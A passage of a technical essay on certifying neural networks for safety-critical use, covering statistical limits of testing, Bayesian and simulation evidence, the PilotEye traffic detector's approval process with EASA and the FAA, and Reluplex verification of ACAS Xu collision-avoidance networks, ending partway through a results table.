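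Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the RAND Corporation, did the same calculation for cars, using miles instead of hours. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show at 95 per cent confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive

*n* = 3.0/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015.

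Cars exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 5 per cent chance of passing this test, and cars ten times safer would still fail about a quarter of the time. Kalra and Paddock estimate that a test would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Only a fleet already in service, such as Waymo's, is likely to drive anything close to that distance.

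Less serious events are much easier to measure because they are more common. Driving 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that driverless cars at least match the human injury rate, and 1.6 million miles without a reported crash would be enough for the crash rate. The death rate can be inferred from the crash rate only if driverless cars have the same mix of minor and fatal crashes as people do. The mix could differ because a car that rarely hits anything at low speed could still fail to detect a pedestrian at high speed.

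### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Two 1993 papers on ordinary software argued against relying on testing alone. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would fail on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so seeing a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

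Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to track how the failure rate falls as developers remove bugs and project the trend forward. Using data from six programs, Butler and Finelli found that even if the trend held perfectly, discovering the last bug that must be removed to meet the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and combine the outputs by voting. Developers would then have to show how rarely the versions fail together, which takes as long as testing one extremely reliable program.

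Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what an observer should believe after a clean run. If the observer starts with no relevant knowledge and the system has run for *t₀* hours without failing, the chance that it survives another *t* hours is

*R(t)* = *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*).

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours. For a ten-hour flight to carry only a one-in-a-billion risk of failure, the failure-free test time, *t₀*, has to be about 10¹⁰ hours, which matches the NASA figure though it is derived differently. An observer who wants an even chance of a million more failure-free hours, but can test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe before testing starts that the system can run that long.

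Debugging also has diminishing returns, because the faults that appear most often are found first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

A rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour would leave roughly a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which Littlewood and Strigini consider a reasonable requirement. Showing beforehand that a system meets it is difficult, which is why development assurance exists. Neither paper shows that the target is absurd or that airliner software is unsafe. Accepting a neural network at DAL A on test results alone would require a kind of proof that nobody has obtained for conventional software either. At 10⁻⁵ per hour, accepting one on test results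 alone is realistic if the test resembles service closely enough.

### Accuracy per frame and failures per hour

Developers usually report a network's accuracy as the percentage of test images it gets right, whereas a failure-rate target is set per hour of operation. A camera network running at 30 frames a second processes 108,000 frames an hour. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it gets about 108 of them wrong every hour. If every wrong frame were a system failure, a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour would allow about one wrong frame in 11 billion.

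Whether the 108 errors matter depends on when they occur. If they are spread evenly, there is one bad frame every 33 seconds, and a tracker, a program that follows an object from frame to frame, can easily bridge a gap of a thirtieth of a second. If all 108 come in a row, the network is wrong for 3.6 seconds, in which time a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 48 metres. The accuracy is 99.9 per cent in both cases. Clusters are likely because successive frames are nearly identical, and glare that causes an error in one frame is usually still there in the next.

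Accuracy alone may also not show which kinds of error a network makes. If pedestrians appear in one frame in 1,000, a network that never reports a pedestrian is 99.9 per cent accurate.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, starts from the system target and works back to the accuracy the network needs. The example is a device that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. Its safety assessment allows it to miss a sign in at most 2 of every 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 images, and a simple program confirms the sign if at least six of them contain a detection. The device therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more images. If *p* is the chance of a miss in each image and the misses are independent,

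P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. With *p* = 0.1, the result is about 0.5 in 10,000. A network that misses one image in ten can therefore meet a target that sounds far beyond it.

The result depends heavily on the images being independent. Suppose the network either sees the sign in all 12 images or, in bad light, misses it in all 12. It still misses one image in ten, but the device now fails in one taxi operation in ten, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that successive images are not independent, uses the assumption only to set the requirements, and says that developers must check those requirements on correlated data. That works if the check counts missed signs as well as missed images. Checking for missed signs would take about 15,000 separate encounters with a sign and no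 failures, by the failure-free formula, or 180,000 images, whereas Pai's generalisation bound requires 26,393 independent samples. The calculation also leaves out false alarms.

### A certificate without access to the network

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate that puts an upper bound on a network's failure rate without anyone inspecting its internals. An authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the network must tolerate, such as glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. The developer then makes many slightly disturbed copies of an image the network classifies correctly, and for each copy records the confidence score of the highest-scoring wrong answer. If these scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), its tail gives an estimate of how often the network would choose a wrong answer, even if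 it never did in the sample. The developer repeats this for many images, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

Extrapolating from the curve greatly reduces the testing needed, but it assumes that the tail keeps the same shape where there are no data. Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small collision-avoidance networks in which the estimates came within 1 per cent of exact results. This is good evidence that the method works for fairly common failures, but weak evidence that it works for failures that happen once in a billion times. Levy and Perl also report that scores from language models often fail the test for a normal distribution, and the formal guarantee does not hold when they do.

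Their example for road vehicles is an automatic emergency braking system with a target of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour. It is a proof of concept with no measured result, and the sampling margin alone would probably make it impractical. They calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far a sample average can stray from the true one. For a margin *m* at confidence *C*, the number of images needed is

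*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/(2*m*²).

Certifying a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ requires a margin of error no larger than 10⁻⁹. Achieving that margin with 99 per cent confidence requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ test images, which would take 73 years to run at a billion images a second. A target of one in 1,000 would need only about 2.3 million images.

The certified rate also excludes images the network gets wrong without any disturbance, because the method starts with images the network already classifies correctly. A developer would have to measure those errors separately and convert the combined rate per image into a rate per hour. Levy and Perl exclude explainability and inputs outside the certified range. The certificate could still be useful for comparing two versions of a network under known disturbances, or for a modest failure-rate target, but it does not solve the problem that Butler and Finelli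 described.

### What prior evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, perhaps from design reviews, simulation results or the record of similar products. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results by starting from a degree of belief and updating it as results arrive. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a cautious version that assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with what the assessor can justify.

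They apply it to RAND's question. Suppose an assessor is 90 per cent sure, before any road test, that a car is 100 times safer than human drivers. In the worst case, the other 10 per cent is the chance that the car is only just worse than human drivers, which is the hardest alternative to rule out. The odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1 for 95 per cent confidence, so the clean miles need only roughly double them. This takes 69 million miles instead of 275 million. An assessor who starts only 10 per cent sure needs the odds to rise 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

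Strong prior evidence can therefore cut the test to a quarter of its length, but someone has to justify the 90 per cent. Littlewood and Strigini show that a good track record contributes little. If a development method has succeeded in all *n* previous uses and nothing else is known, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the next product still has a one-in-12 chance of falling short, even if the projects were alike. Makers of airborne neural networks have few earlier projects to point to. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, adds that expensive analyses claiming accidents will be rare enough are often wrong.

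A single failure can also undo confidence gained this way, and a vague log of that failure can make a system look safer than a detailed one would. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a runtime monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. If it fails once after a long run without failures, and the log records only that a failure occurred, a finite number of further correct decisions restores the assessor's 95 per cent confidence. If the log also records which kind of failure it was, the worst-case analysis may never restore that confidence. The assessor may have trusted the monitor because they believed it almost never makes that kind of mistake, and one example undermines that belief.

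Salako and Muhammad also relaxed the assumption that failures are independent, and found that assuming independence had given the most optimistic result in their scenario. When failures could cluster, confidence rose at first with each failure-free decision but then fell, because a very long run without failures might mean only that conditions had been easy. The analysis covers only failures per decision and does not yet give the risk per hour of driving, for the same reasons that frame accuracy is not a failure rate.

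### What simulation can add

Simulation makes test hours cheap. A thousand simulators running in real time could complete 300,000 hours in under two weeks. Three billion hours would still take them more than 300 years, so developers often concentrate on dangerous conditions and then correct for how rare those conditions are. Suppose low sun on a wet runway occurs in one approach in 10,000, and a runway detector fails in 5 of 10,000 simulated approaches of that kind. The condition then contributes

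(1/10,000) × (5/10,000) = 5 × 10⁻⁸

failures per approach, a figure that ordinary simulated flights would take tens of millions of approaches to reveal. But if low sun on a wet runway is really ten times as common, the risk is ten times as high, and more simulation will not expose the mistake.

The simulated images also have to affect the network as real ones do. If real snow hides runway markings in a way that simulated snow does not, the detector could pass a billion simulated approaches and still fail on its first approach in real snow. Someone has to test the simulator against reality, and the strictest targets require confidence that it omits almost nothing important.

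Interpreting road tests often requires simulation. When a driver or monitor brakes, the test doesn't show whether the car would have crashed otherwise. Developers can simulate the recorded scene without the braking, but the result depends on how they model the other road users. Kalra and Paddock recommended supplementing road tests with simulation and other methods, but expected some uncertainty about safety to remain when the cars went on sale.

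### Whether reliability can replace an explanation

The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for relying on performance in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). The paper points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that they still use lithium for bipolar disorder without fully knowing why it helps. Medical theories that sounded convincing have also led to harmful treatments. London concludes that people should judge a diagnostic system by careful tests of its accuracy, and use it only for tasks on which it has passed them. Maya Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) takes a similar position, arguing that the demand for interpretability is poorly defined and that people usually want it for some further purpose, such as preventing discrimination, which they can often pursue directly.

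In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that developers should build models people can follow from the start, and that these are often just as accurate as opaque ones. She objects to explanations added afterwards, because an explanation that matched the network perfectly would be as complicated as the network, and a simpler one must sometimes be wrong. In one of her examples, a method that highlights influential parts of an image marked much the same parts of a husky photograph as evidence for "husky" and for "flute". Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as criminal records, where a few short rules predicted rearrest about as well as a commercial system. For camera images, researchers have built networks that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but it is less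 clear that they can match the best opaque networks on a task like finding runways in haze.

London's comparison with medicine works for failure rates that medical trials can test. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, the failure-free formula gives 95 per cent confidence that it affects fewer than about one in 1,000. That can be enough for a drug that treats a serious illness. It would also be enough for a network whose failure has only minor effects, but the target rate for a catastrophic failure is a million times lower.

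The more basic objection to London is that tests cover only the conditions sampled. The classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow behind them would have passed any test whose photographs also showed wolves in snow and dogs without it. Krishnan could rightly answer that the remedy is a better test, with wolves on grass and dogs in snow, but someone has to suspect the snow before designing that test. Examining what the network responds to is a good way to discover such a problem, so explanations are valuable during development even if the final decision rests on measured performance.

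However, an explanation cannot provide the missing failure rate. An engineer who knows that a detector relies on runway markings still doesn't know how often worn paint will make it fail. For the strictest targets, designers can instead give the network a less critical job. In Pai's example, the safety assessment rates a failure of the warning as minor because the pilot is still expected to see the No Entry sign. The network's target is loose enough to test only because the assessment assumes the pilot will keep looking.

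## PilotEye, a neural network that spots aircraft for the pilot

PilotEye uses a camera and a neural network to warn pilots of light aircraft about other air traffic. Most collision-warning equipment depends on signals from other aircraft, but gliders, balloons, drones and birds may send none. As with Pai's sign detector, the safety assessment assumes that the pilot keeps looking out of the window, even though PilotEye was designed to help because pilots who do so still miss some traffic.

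Avidyne, a US avionics manufacturer, supplies PilotEye's hardware, and the Swiss company Daedalean supplies the network. Daedalean also worked with EASA on two reports about how an authority could approve such a network. The second, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), uses Daedalean's traffic detector as its worked example. Several Daedalean employees co-wrote it, so the company helped design the method by which authorities would judge its product.

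### From camera to cockpit display

The example system has one camera on the nose that takes 12-megapixel images. Conventional software masks out any part of the aircraft in view, adjusts the colour values to a standard range and cuts the image into squares of 512 by 512 pixels (54 if they don't overlap). The network processes each square and draws a box around anything it classifies as an aircraft. It gives each box a confidence score for each category, for example 0.9 for an aeroplane, 0.05 for a helicopter and 0.05 for nothing at all.

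A conventional tracker then links the boxes from successive images. A single detection creates only a tentative track, which the pilot doesn't see. If later detections match it, the tracker confirms the track and sends it to the display. If the network misses the aircraft in a few images, the tracker can estimate the aircraft's position from its earlier movement. Requiring more detections before confirming a track removes more false alarms but delays the warning, and two aircraft flying head-on at 120 knots each get about 123 metres closer every second.

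About once a second, the system reports each aircraft's position, size and time to collision, with a measure of uncertainty. The display combines these tracks with traffic from other sources and uses a different symbol for aircraft that only the camera has found. It can also show the pilot a small photograph of each one. The example system is for clear daylight, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, and sends no warnings below 300 feet.

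Cima and colleagues deliberately confine machine learning to the step that draws boxes around aircraft in the image. Engineers can trace the masking, tracking and display software to requirements in the usual way, but they can't do this for the boxes the network produces. If the network never detects an aircraft, the tracker cannot follow it.

### What a mistake could cause

Cima and colleagues rate the loss of traffic detection for two systems, one that advises a pilot and one that feeds an autopilot with nobody aboard to check it.

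| Loss of traffic detection | Advising a pilot | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| System reports the loss, no threat nearby | Minor | Minor |
| System reports the loss, threat nearby | Minor | Hazardous |
| Nobody is warned, no threat nearby | Major | Hazardous |
| Nobody is warned, threat nearby | Hazardous | Catastrophic |

For a system that advises a pilot, unnoticed misleading information gets the same ratings as an unannounced loss. A false detection mostly wastes the pilot's attention on an empty patch of sky. False detections matter more near the ground, where vehicles and parked aircraft could set off alarms during take-off or landing, so Cima and colleagues rate a failure to suppress warnings below 300 feet as major.

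The pilot's presence lowers three of the four ratings by at least one class. Those lower ratings depend on the stated assumption that crews with the system "do not reduce their alertness" to other traffic. Boeing made a similar assumption about how pilots would react to MCAS, and that assumption also lowered the severity rating.

Avidyne and Daedalean sought approval at DAL C, the level for major failures. The hazardous rating in the last row would normally require DAL B, and the public version of the analysis omits the section that assigns the level. The companies probably argued that a detector failure is hazardous only if it coincides with an unrelated event, another aircraft on a collision course. They also had a practical reason to seek only DAL C, because EASA would not initially accept supervised learning at DAL A or B. Daedalean planned to start at DAL C with systems that advise pilots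 and move to DAL B for systems that control the aircraft directly.

DAL C is still demanding for a neural network, because the argument that a network can meet DO-178C's looser objectives at DAL D does not hold at this stricter level. Luuk van Dijk of Daedalean told Aviation Today (2021) that advisory uses may sound modest but "carry actual safety risks".

### Building the evidence

Learning assurance has to replace traceability. Engineers usually draw ordinary software development as a V that runs down from requirements to code and back up through the tests. EASA and Daedalean made it a W by adding a second descent and climb. Developers first train a network and verify it on their own computers, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again.

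The work starts with requirements for the data. If the ODD includes low sun, hazy valleys and aircraft against dark forest, the images must include them in realistic proportions. Cima and colleagues require the development images and the images seen in flight to be independent samples from the same distribution. Daedalean flew over different regions of Europe and the United States to collect images. Daedalean's *Behind the Scenes* describes tracking every piece of data from its source through labelling to the training or test set.

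Developers then choose the network's design and the measures of error before they train it. For a traffic detector, the basic measures are how often it misses an aircraft and how often it reports one that isn't there. Developers set the test images aside until the network is finished, because if they tried many networks on them and kept the best, they could end up with one that just happens to do well on those images. In *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, says the company verifies the algorithm on a separate data set and then locks it.

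The second half of the W covers moving the network onto the aircraft. Flight computers have less capacity than the machines used for training, so developers may round the weights to fewer digits or remove some of them. Each change can alter the outputs, so the original network's good test score may not hold for the modified version. The last step is an independent check that the developers used the data correctly and that the data still matches the requirements.

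Daedalean also tests the complete system against hundreds of scenarios that vary the weather and the positions of both aircraft. In one, the aircraft carrying the system is flying at 8,000 feet when an intruder approaches at 150 knots and about the same height. The company uses simulated video and real footage altered to fit the scenario.

### How far a good test result carries

A generalisation bound is a mathematical limit on how much worse a network could perform on new images than on those its developers have measured. In simplified form, it promises that

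average error in service < measured error + ε,

where ε shrinks as the number of images grows. The bound is useful only if ε is small, and its size depends on which images the developers measured.

If the test images played no part in training, Hoeffding's inequality gives an ε that doesn't depend on the size of the network. With 10,000 independent images and 95 per cent confidence, ε is about 0.012, so a measured miss rate of 2 per cent could be at most about 3.2 per cent in service.

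Using the training images is harder, because the training algorithm chose the weights to fit them. A simple textbook bound allows for every network that training could have produced. For *W* weights of 8 bits each and *n* training images, at 95 per cent confidence,

ε = √[(8*W* ln 2 + 3)/(2*n*)].

With a million images, ε is about 0.05 for a network with 1,000 weights and about 1.7 for one with a million weights. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the second bound is uninformative, though the larger network may still perform very well.

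Researchers have found tighter bounds, but the same problem remains for large networks. In *MLEAP*, a two-year research project for EASA that reported in May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues computed several bounds on small examples and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage on aircraft and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft. The bounds were precise enough for moderately sized networks to give some confidence that test performance would carry over to new data, but they were inconclusive for deep networks. The researchers also warn that some measures based on the size of the weights predict better generalisation for networks that generalise worse. MLEAP did not examine PilotEye, but Gouverneur describes Daedalean's networks as having millions of parameters, so PilotEye's safety case probably depends more on separate test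 images than on these bounds.

Even a tight bound covers only the average error. Suppose 5 per cent of intruders appear against dark terrain and the detector misses 40 per cent of those, but only 0.5 per cent of all others. Its overall miss rate is about 2.5 per cent, which doesn't reveal the much higher rate against dark terrain. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to measure errors separately in different parts of the ODD. Errors concentrated in one part of the ODD are also likely to persist from one image to the next, and trackers handle persistent errors worst.

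Someone also has to show that the images represent the operational design domain (ODD), and the MLEAP project found no single tool that could do this. Galibert and colleagues identified more than 15 factors that affect whether a data set is complete and representative. None of the methods they tested could isolate even some of these factors, and all needed experts to interpret the results. They recommend combining statistical tests, simulation and analysis of individual errors. This is sensible, but the authority still has to judge when the combination is enough.

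### Uncertain detections and unfamiliar images

A detection is more useful to a pilot or a tracker if its confidence score is accurate. A network is called calibrated if its scores match its accuracy, so that about 70 per cent of detections with a score of 0.7 are correct. Modern networks are often poorly calibrated, and their scores can be much higher than their accuracy. Developers can correct the scores after training by using images with known answers, but the correction works only for similar images.

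The system therefore needs a way to recognise unfamiliar images. A colour image 512 pixels square contains 786,432 numbers, too many for most statistical methods to compare directly. Developers can instead check a few known quantities, such as altitude, time of day, brightness and contrast. Checking parts of the image separately helps, because the sun may overexpose one corner while the overall brightness looks normal. Developers can also train a second network to compress and rebuild images. If it rebuilds an image badly, the image is probably unlike those used in training.

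These checks can flag an image as possibly unfamiliar but can't confirm it, and Cima and colleagues want developers to estimate how often unfamiliar images get through. They also argue that a simple runtime monitor can't make up for weak evidence about the network. A monitor that could notice the detector had missed a glider would have to find gliders too, so it would be about as complex as the detector. They prefer to treat the network, the tracker and the check for unfamiliar images as one system and assure all of it to a high level. Their reasoning is convincing for this task, because no simpler instrument can locate an aircraft that isn't transmitting.

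### Whether the evidence amounts to an explanation

Cima and colleagues accept that nobody can explain in understandable terms what a neural network's millions of weights do. They argue that good data, a controlled training process and statistical guarantees together explain why the system works, and they even call this a mathematical proof of correctness. They consider it a stronger general explanation than anyone can give for a complex human decision.

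The guarantees limit an average error rate under assumptions about the data, so the evidence falls short of a proof, and the MLEAP results weaken the mathematical part for deep networks. The evidence also doesn't meet EASA's definition of explainability, which concerns how the system reached its output. A record of careful training and a low miss rate can justify using a detector, and may be enough for approval at a modest assurance level, but they don't explain why it missed a particular glider.

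Explanations of individual outputs have a smaller role in this scheme, but during development they can reveal that the data failed to represent the ODD. One of Daedalean's networks identified a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included Robinson R66 helicopters, whose rotors sit on a part shaped much like a cone. Developers who find such a pattern can add images that don't follow it. Cima and colleagues treat pictures of a network's internal features mainly as sanity checks, and caution that applying such methods blindly can create false confidence.

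In flight, explanations are for the pilot. A zoomed-in photograph of the aircraft explains a correct detection very well, without any description of how the network works. No comparable explanation exists for a missed aircraft. Cima and colleagues acknowledge that it may be harder to explain why the system found nothing, and that a miss can be the more dangerous error.

### Standards and the FAA

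Avidyne applied before there was an agreed standard for airborne machine learning. Since 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing one, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. It is meant to give developers and authorities a common process for developing and assuring aviation equipment that contains machine learning, so that each applicant no longer has to negotiate the method from scratch. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August and September 2025. The standard was still a draft in autumn 2026. By mid-2027, EUROCAE plans to issue supporting information, worked examples and a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning.

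Without a standard, the authorities set terms for the individual project. According to Daedalean, EASA issued a certification review item and the FAA an issue paper in April 2022. Authorities use these documents to record how an applicant should deal with a matter that the rules don't settle.

EASA and the FAA agree that the central difficulty is software whose "implementation is learned, rather than designed". This is the FAA's description of machine learning, as quoted in AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, an article written from Daedalean's side. EASA has written detailed objectives for data, training, explanations and human factors, which vary by AI level. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) instead mostly sets principles, such as working within existing approval processes, starting with lower-risk uses and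 relying on industry standards. PilotEye is what the roadmap calls a "learned" system, which is fixed before use, as opposed to a "learning" system, which continues to change.

The FAA has also explored EASA's method. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* describes a study of the W-shaped process that used a runway detector. In flight tests, the detector found runways that were not in its training data. In other research for the FAA, Paul, Prince and colleagues apply a different method, called "overarching properties", to a system that helps align an aircraft with the runway. An applicant using this method argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system delivers it, and that anything else the system does is acceptably safe. This gives applicants more freedom in choosing evidence, but the last argument is especially hard to make for a neural network,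 because nobody can list everything else it does. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), another report in the FAA's research programme, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

### An approval that kept moving

Avidyne applied to the FAA in December 2021 for a supplemental type certificate, which approves a modification to an existing aircraft design. EASA was to validate the work at the same time. Daedalean first expected approval in 2023. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* later gave the expected date as the end of 2024 or early 2025. By summer 2025 Daedalean was aiming for the end of that year. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager had said approval was possible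 in early 2026.

The companies had passed two of four audits by mid-2025, and *Daedalean PilotEye*, from the US pilots' association AOPA, reported that the third would begin that summer. The third audit usually covers verification, so the authorities had not finished examining the test evidence when Daedalean forecast approval within months. In October 2025, AOPA wrote that no authority had certified any safety-critical AI for civil aviation.

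PilotEye apparently still had no approval in late 2026. *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) listed it in September among AI products for light aircraft, but neither the companies nor the authorities seem to have announced a certificate. The reason for the delay is not public and could be the network, the hardware, the new approval method or the business, so the delay is weak evidence that learning assurance can't work. But five years of cooperation with two authorities had not produced a first example for others to follow.

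EASA had expected another product to come first. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, reported that AI might appear within a year in runway overrun alerting systems, which warn a crew that the aircraft may not stop before the end of the runway, and later in traffic detection. Conventional overrun alerting systems are already in use, but it is unclear whether any authority has approved one that uses machine learning.

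In August 2025 the Dutch drone manufacturer Destinus announced that it would buy Daedalean and use its technology in unmanned aircraft for civil and military customers. In the table above, an unannounced failure to detect a threat rises from hazardous to catastrophic when there is no pilot, so evidence gathered at DAL C for a system that advises a pilot would not be enough for a civil drone that relies on the same detector.

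### What the pilot can check

PilotEye's photograph helps a pilot judge a warning. If it shows a glider, the pilot can look in that direction and turn away, and if it shows a cloud, the pilot can ignore it. But the system is most useful at long range, where the pilot is least able to check it. The network can detect an aircraft from a few pixels, which appear as only a smudge in the photograph. A pilot who then looks outside and finds nothing can't tell whether the warning was false or the aircraft is still too small to see.

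An empty display can mean that there are no aircraft nearby or that the system has missed a glider, and it gives the pilot nothing in particular to check. The system can warn that poor light has degraded it, but it cannot warn of an aircraft it has missed in a clear image. The pilot's only protection against a miss is to search the whole sky as carefully as without the system.

The benefit of a detector depends partly on how much the pilot comes to rely on it, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a pilot alone misses 20 per cent of dangerous intruders. With a detector that misses 10 per cent, and whose errors are unrelated to the pilot's, only 2 per cent get past both. If the pilot begins to rely on the detector and misses 60 per cent, 6 per cent get past both, which is still better than the pilot alone. But if the detector misses 30 per cent and the pilot comes to miss 80 per cent,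 24 per cent get past both, which is worse than the pilot alone. The errors may also be related, since a dark aircraft against dark forest is hard for both a person and a camera to find.

A good enough detector could therefore make flying safer even if pilots became less watchful. That would be a good reason to install it, but it would not justify a severity rating that assumes pilots stay alert. Testing the network on recorded images can't show whether they do, so researchers would have to measure how often ordinary pilots who have used the system for many hours still spot aircraft that it misses.

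Service records would be slow to provide an answer. Hughes (2023) reported in Avionics News that Daedalean expected about 100 installations a year. If each aircraft flew 100 hours a year, the fleet would take nearly eight years to fly the 300,000 failure-free hours that correspond to a major failure. Many failures would still go unrecorded, because if neither the pilot nor the detector notices a glider and it passes safely, nobody knows to report it.

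## ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance network checked by proof

PilotEye's developers can test only a sample of the images their network may receive. When a network has just five numerical inputs, researchers can sometimes prove a statement about every input in a given range. They have done this most often with an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone which way to turn to avoid another aircraft, called the intruder.

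### A table compressed into 45 networks

ACAS Xu normally stores its decisions in a large table, which its designers computed by weighing the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts. For each situation, the table scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn changes the drone's heading by 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn changes it by 3 degrees per second.

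Seven values describe the situation: the distance to the intruder (ρ), its direction from the drone's nose (θ), its heading relative to the drone's (ψ), the two speeds (*v*_own and *v*_int), the time until the aircraft are at the same height (τ), and the previous advisory.

The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for many aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to approximate it. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of τ. Each network takes the remaining five values as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 nodes and produces five scores. Each has about 13,000 weights, and all 45 fit in 3 megabytes.

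*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that the networks performed as well as the table in simulated encounters. In *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026), Boniol, Brunel and colleagues compared the networks' individual decisions with the table's. The five networks they tested matched the table in 92 to 99 per cent of the situations where its advisory is "clear of conflict", but in only 57 to 70 per cent of those where its advisory is a turn. The table and networks may come from different versions, since this table has ten values of τ. Both results could also be right, because a drone that makes a weak turn instead of a strong one may still miss the intruder.

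### One property as a set of bounds

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, wrote ten properties that the networks should have and built a program, also called Reluplex, to check them. The third property is that if the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not answer clear of conflict. As bounds on the inputs, "directly ahead and flying towards the drone" becomes

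1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800 feet,
−0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06 radians,
ψ ≥ 3.10 radians,
*v*_own ≥ 980 and *v*_int ≥ 960 feet per second.

The intruder is therefore within about 3.4 degrees of the drone's nose and flying in almost exactly the opposite direction. The output bound is that the score for "clear of conflict" must not be the lowest of the five.

Engineers could test millions of inputs within these bounds and still miss one that produces a forbidden output. Reluplex searches for such an input, called a counterexample. If it shows that none exists, the property holds for every input within the bounds.

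### How Reluplex searches

A node is active if its weighted sum is positive, in which case it outputs that sum, and otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. Once every node's state is fixed, the network reduces to a set of linear equations, and a standard algorithm called simplex can find a solution or show that none exists. But 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 10⁹⁰, far too many to try one by one.

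A network with two nodes shows how to avoid trying them all. Suppose that

*a* = max(0, *x*),
*b* = max(0, −*x*),
*y* = *a* + *b*,

where *x* lies between −1 and 1, and the property is that *y* never exceeds 1. Each node's output lies between 0 and 1, so these ranges alone would allow *y* to reach 2. The search therefore splits on whether the first node is active:

- If it is active, *x* is positive and *a* = *x*. The second node must then be inactive, so *y* = *x*, which is at most 1.
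- If it is inactive, *x* is zero or negative and *a* = 0. Then *y* = −*x*, which is also at most 1.

Neither case allows a counterexample, so the property is proved. The search needed only one split because the state of the first node determined the state of the second. If the property had been that *y* never exceeds 0.8, the first case would have produced a counterexample, such as *x* = 0.9.

Reluplex delays splitting as long as possible. It starts from a trial solution in which some nodes have the wrong output for their input, repairs these one at a time, and splits on a node only after repairing it five times. It also repeatedly narrows the range of values each node can take, which often shows that a node must be active or must be inactive. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10 per cent of the nodes, there was often no need to split on the rest. This is not guaranteed,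 and in the worst case the running time grows exponentially with the size of the network.

### What the ten properties showed

The times below are totals for the checks that finished.

| Property | Networks checked | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: score for clear of conflict stays below a limit | 45 | Held for 41; 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1; failed for 35 | 23 |
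| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held | 7.8 |
| 4. Slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: never clear of conflict | 42 | Held | 3.5 |
| 5. Nearby intruder approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder far enough away: clear of conflict | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
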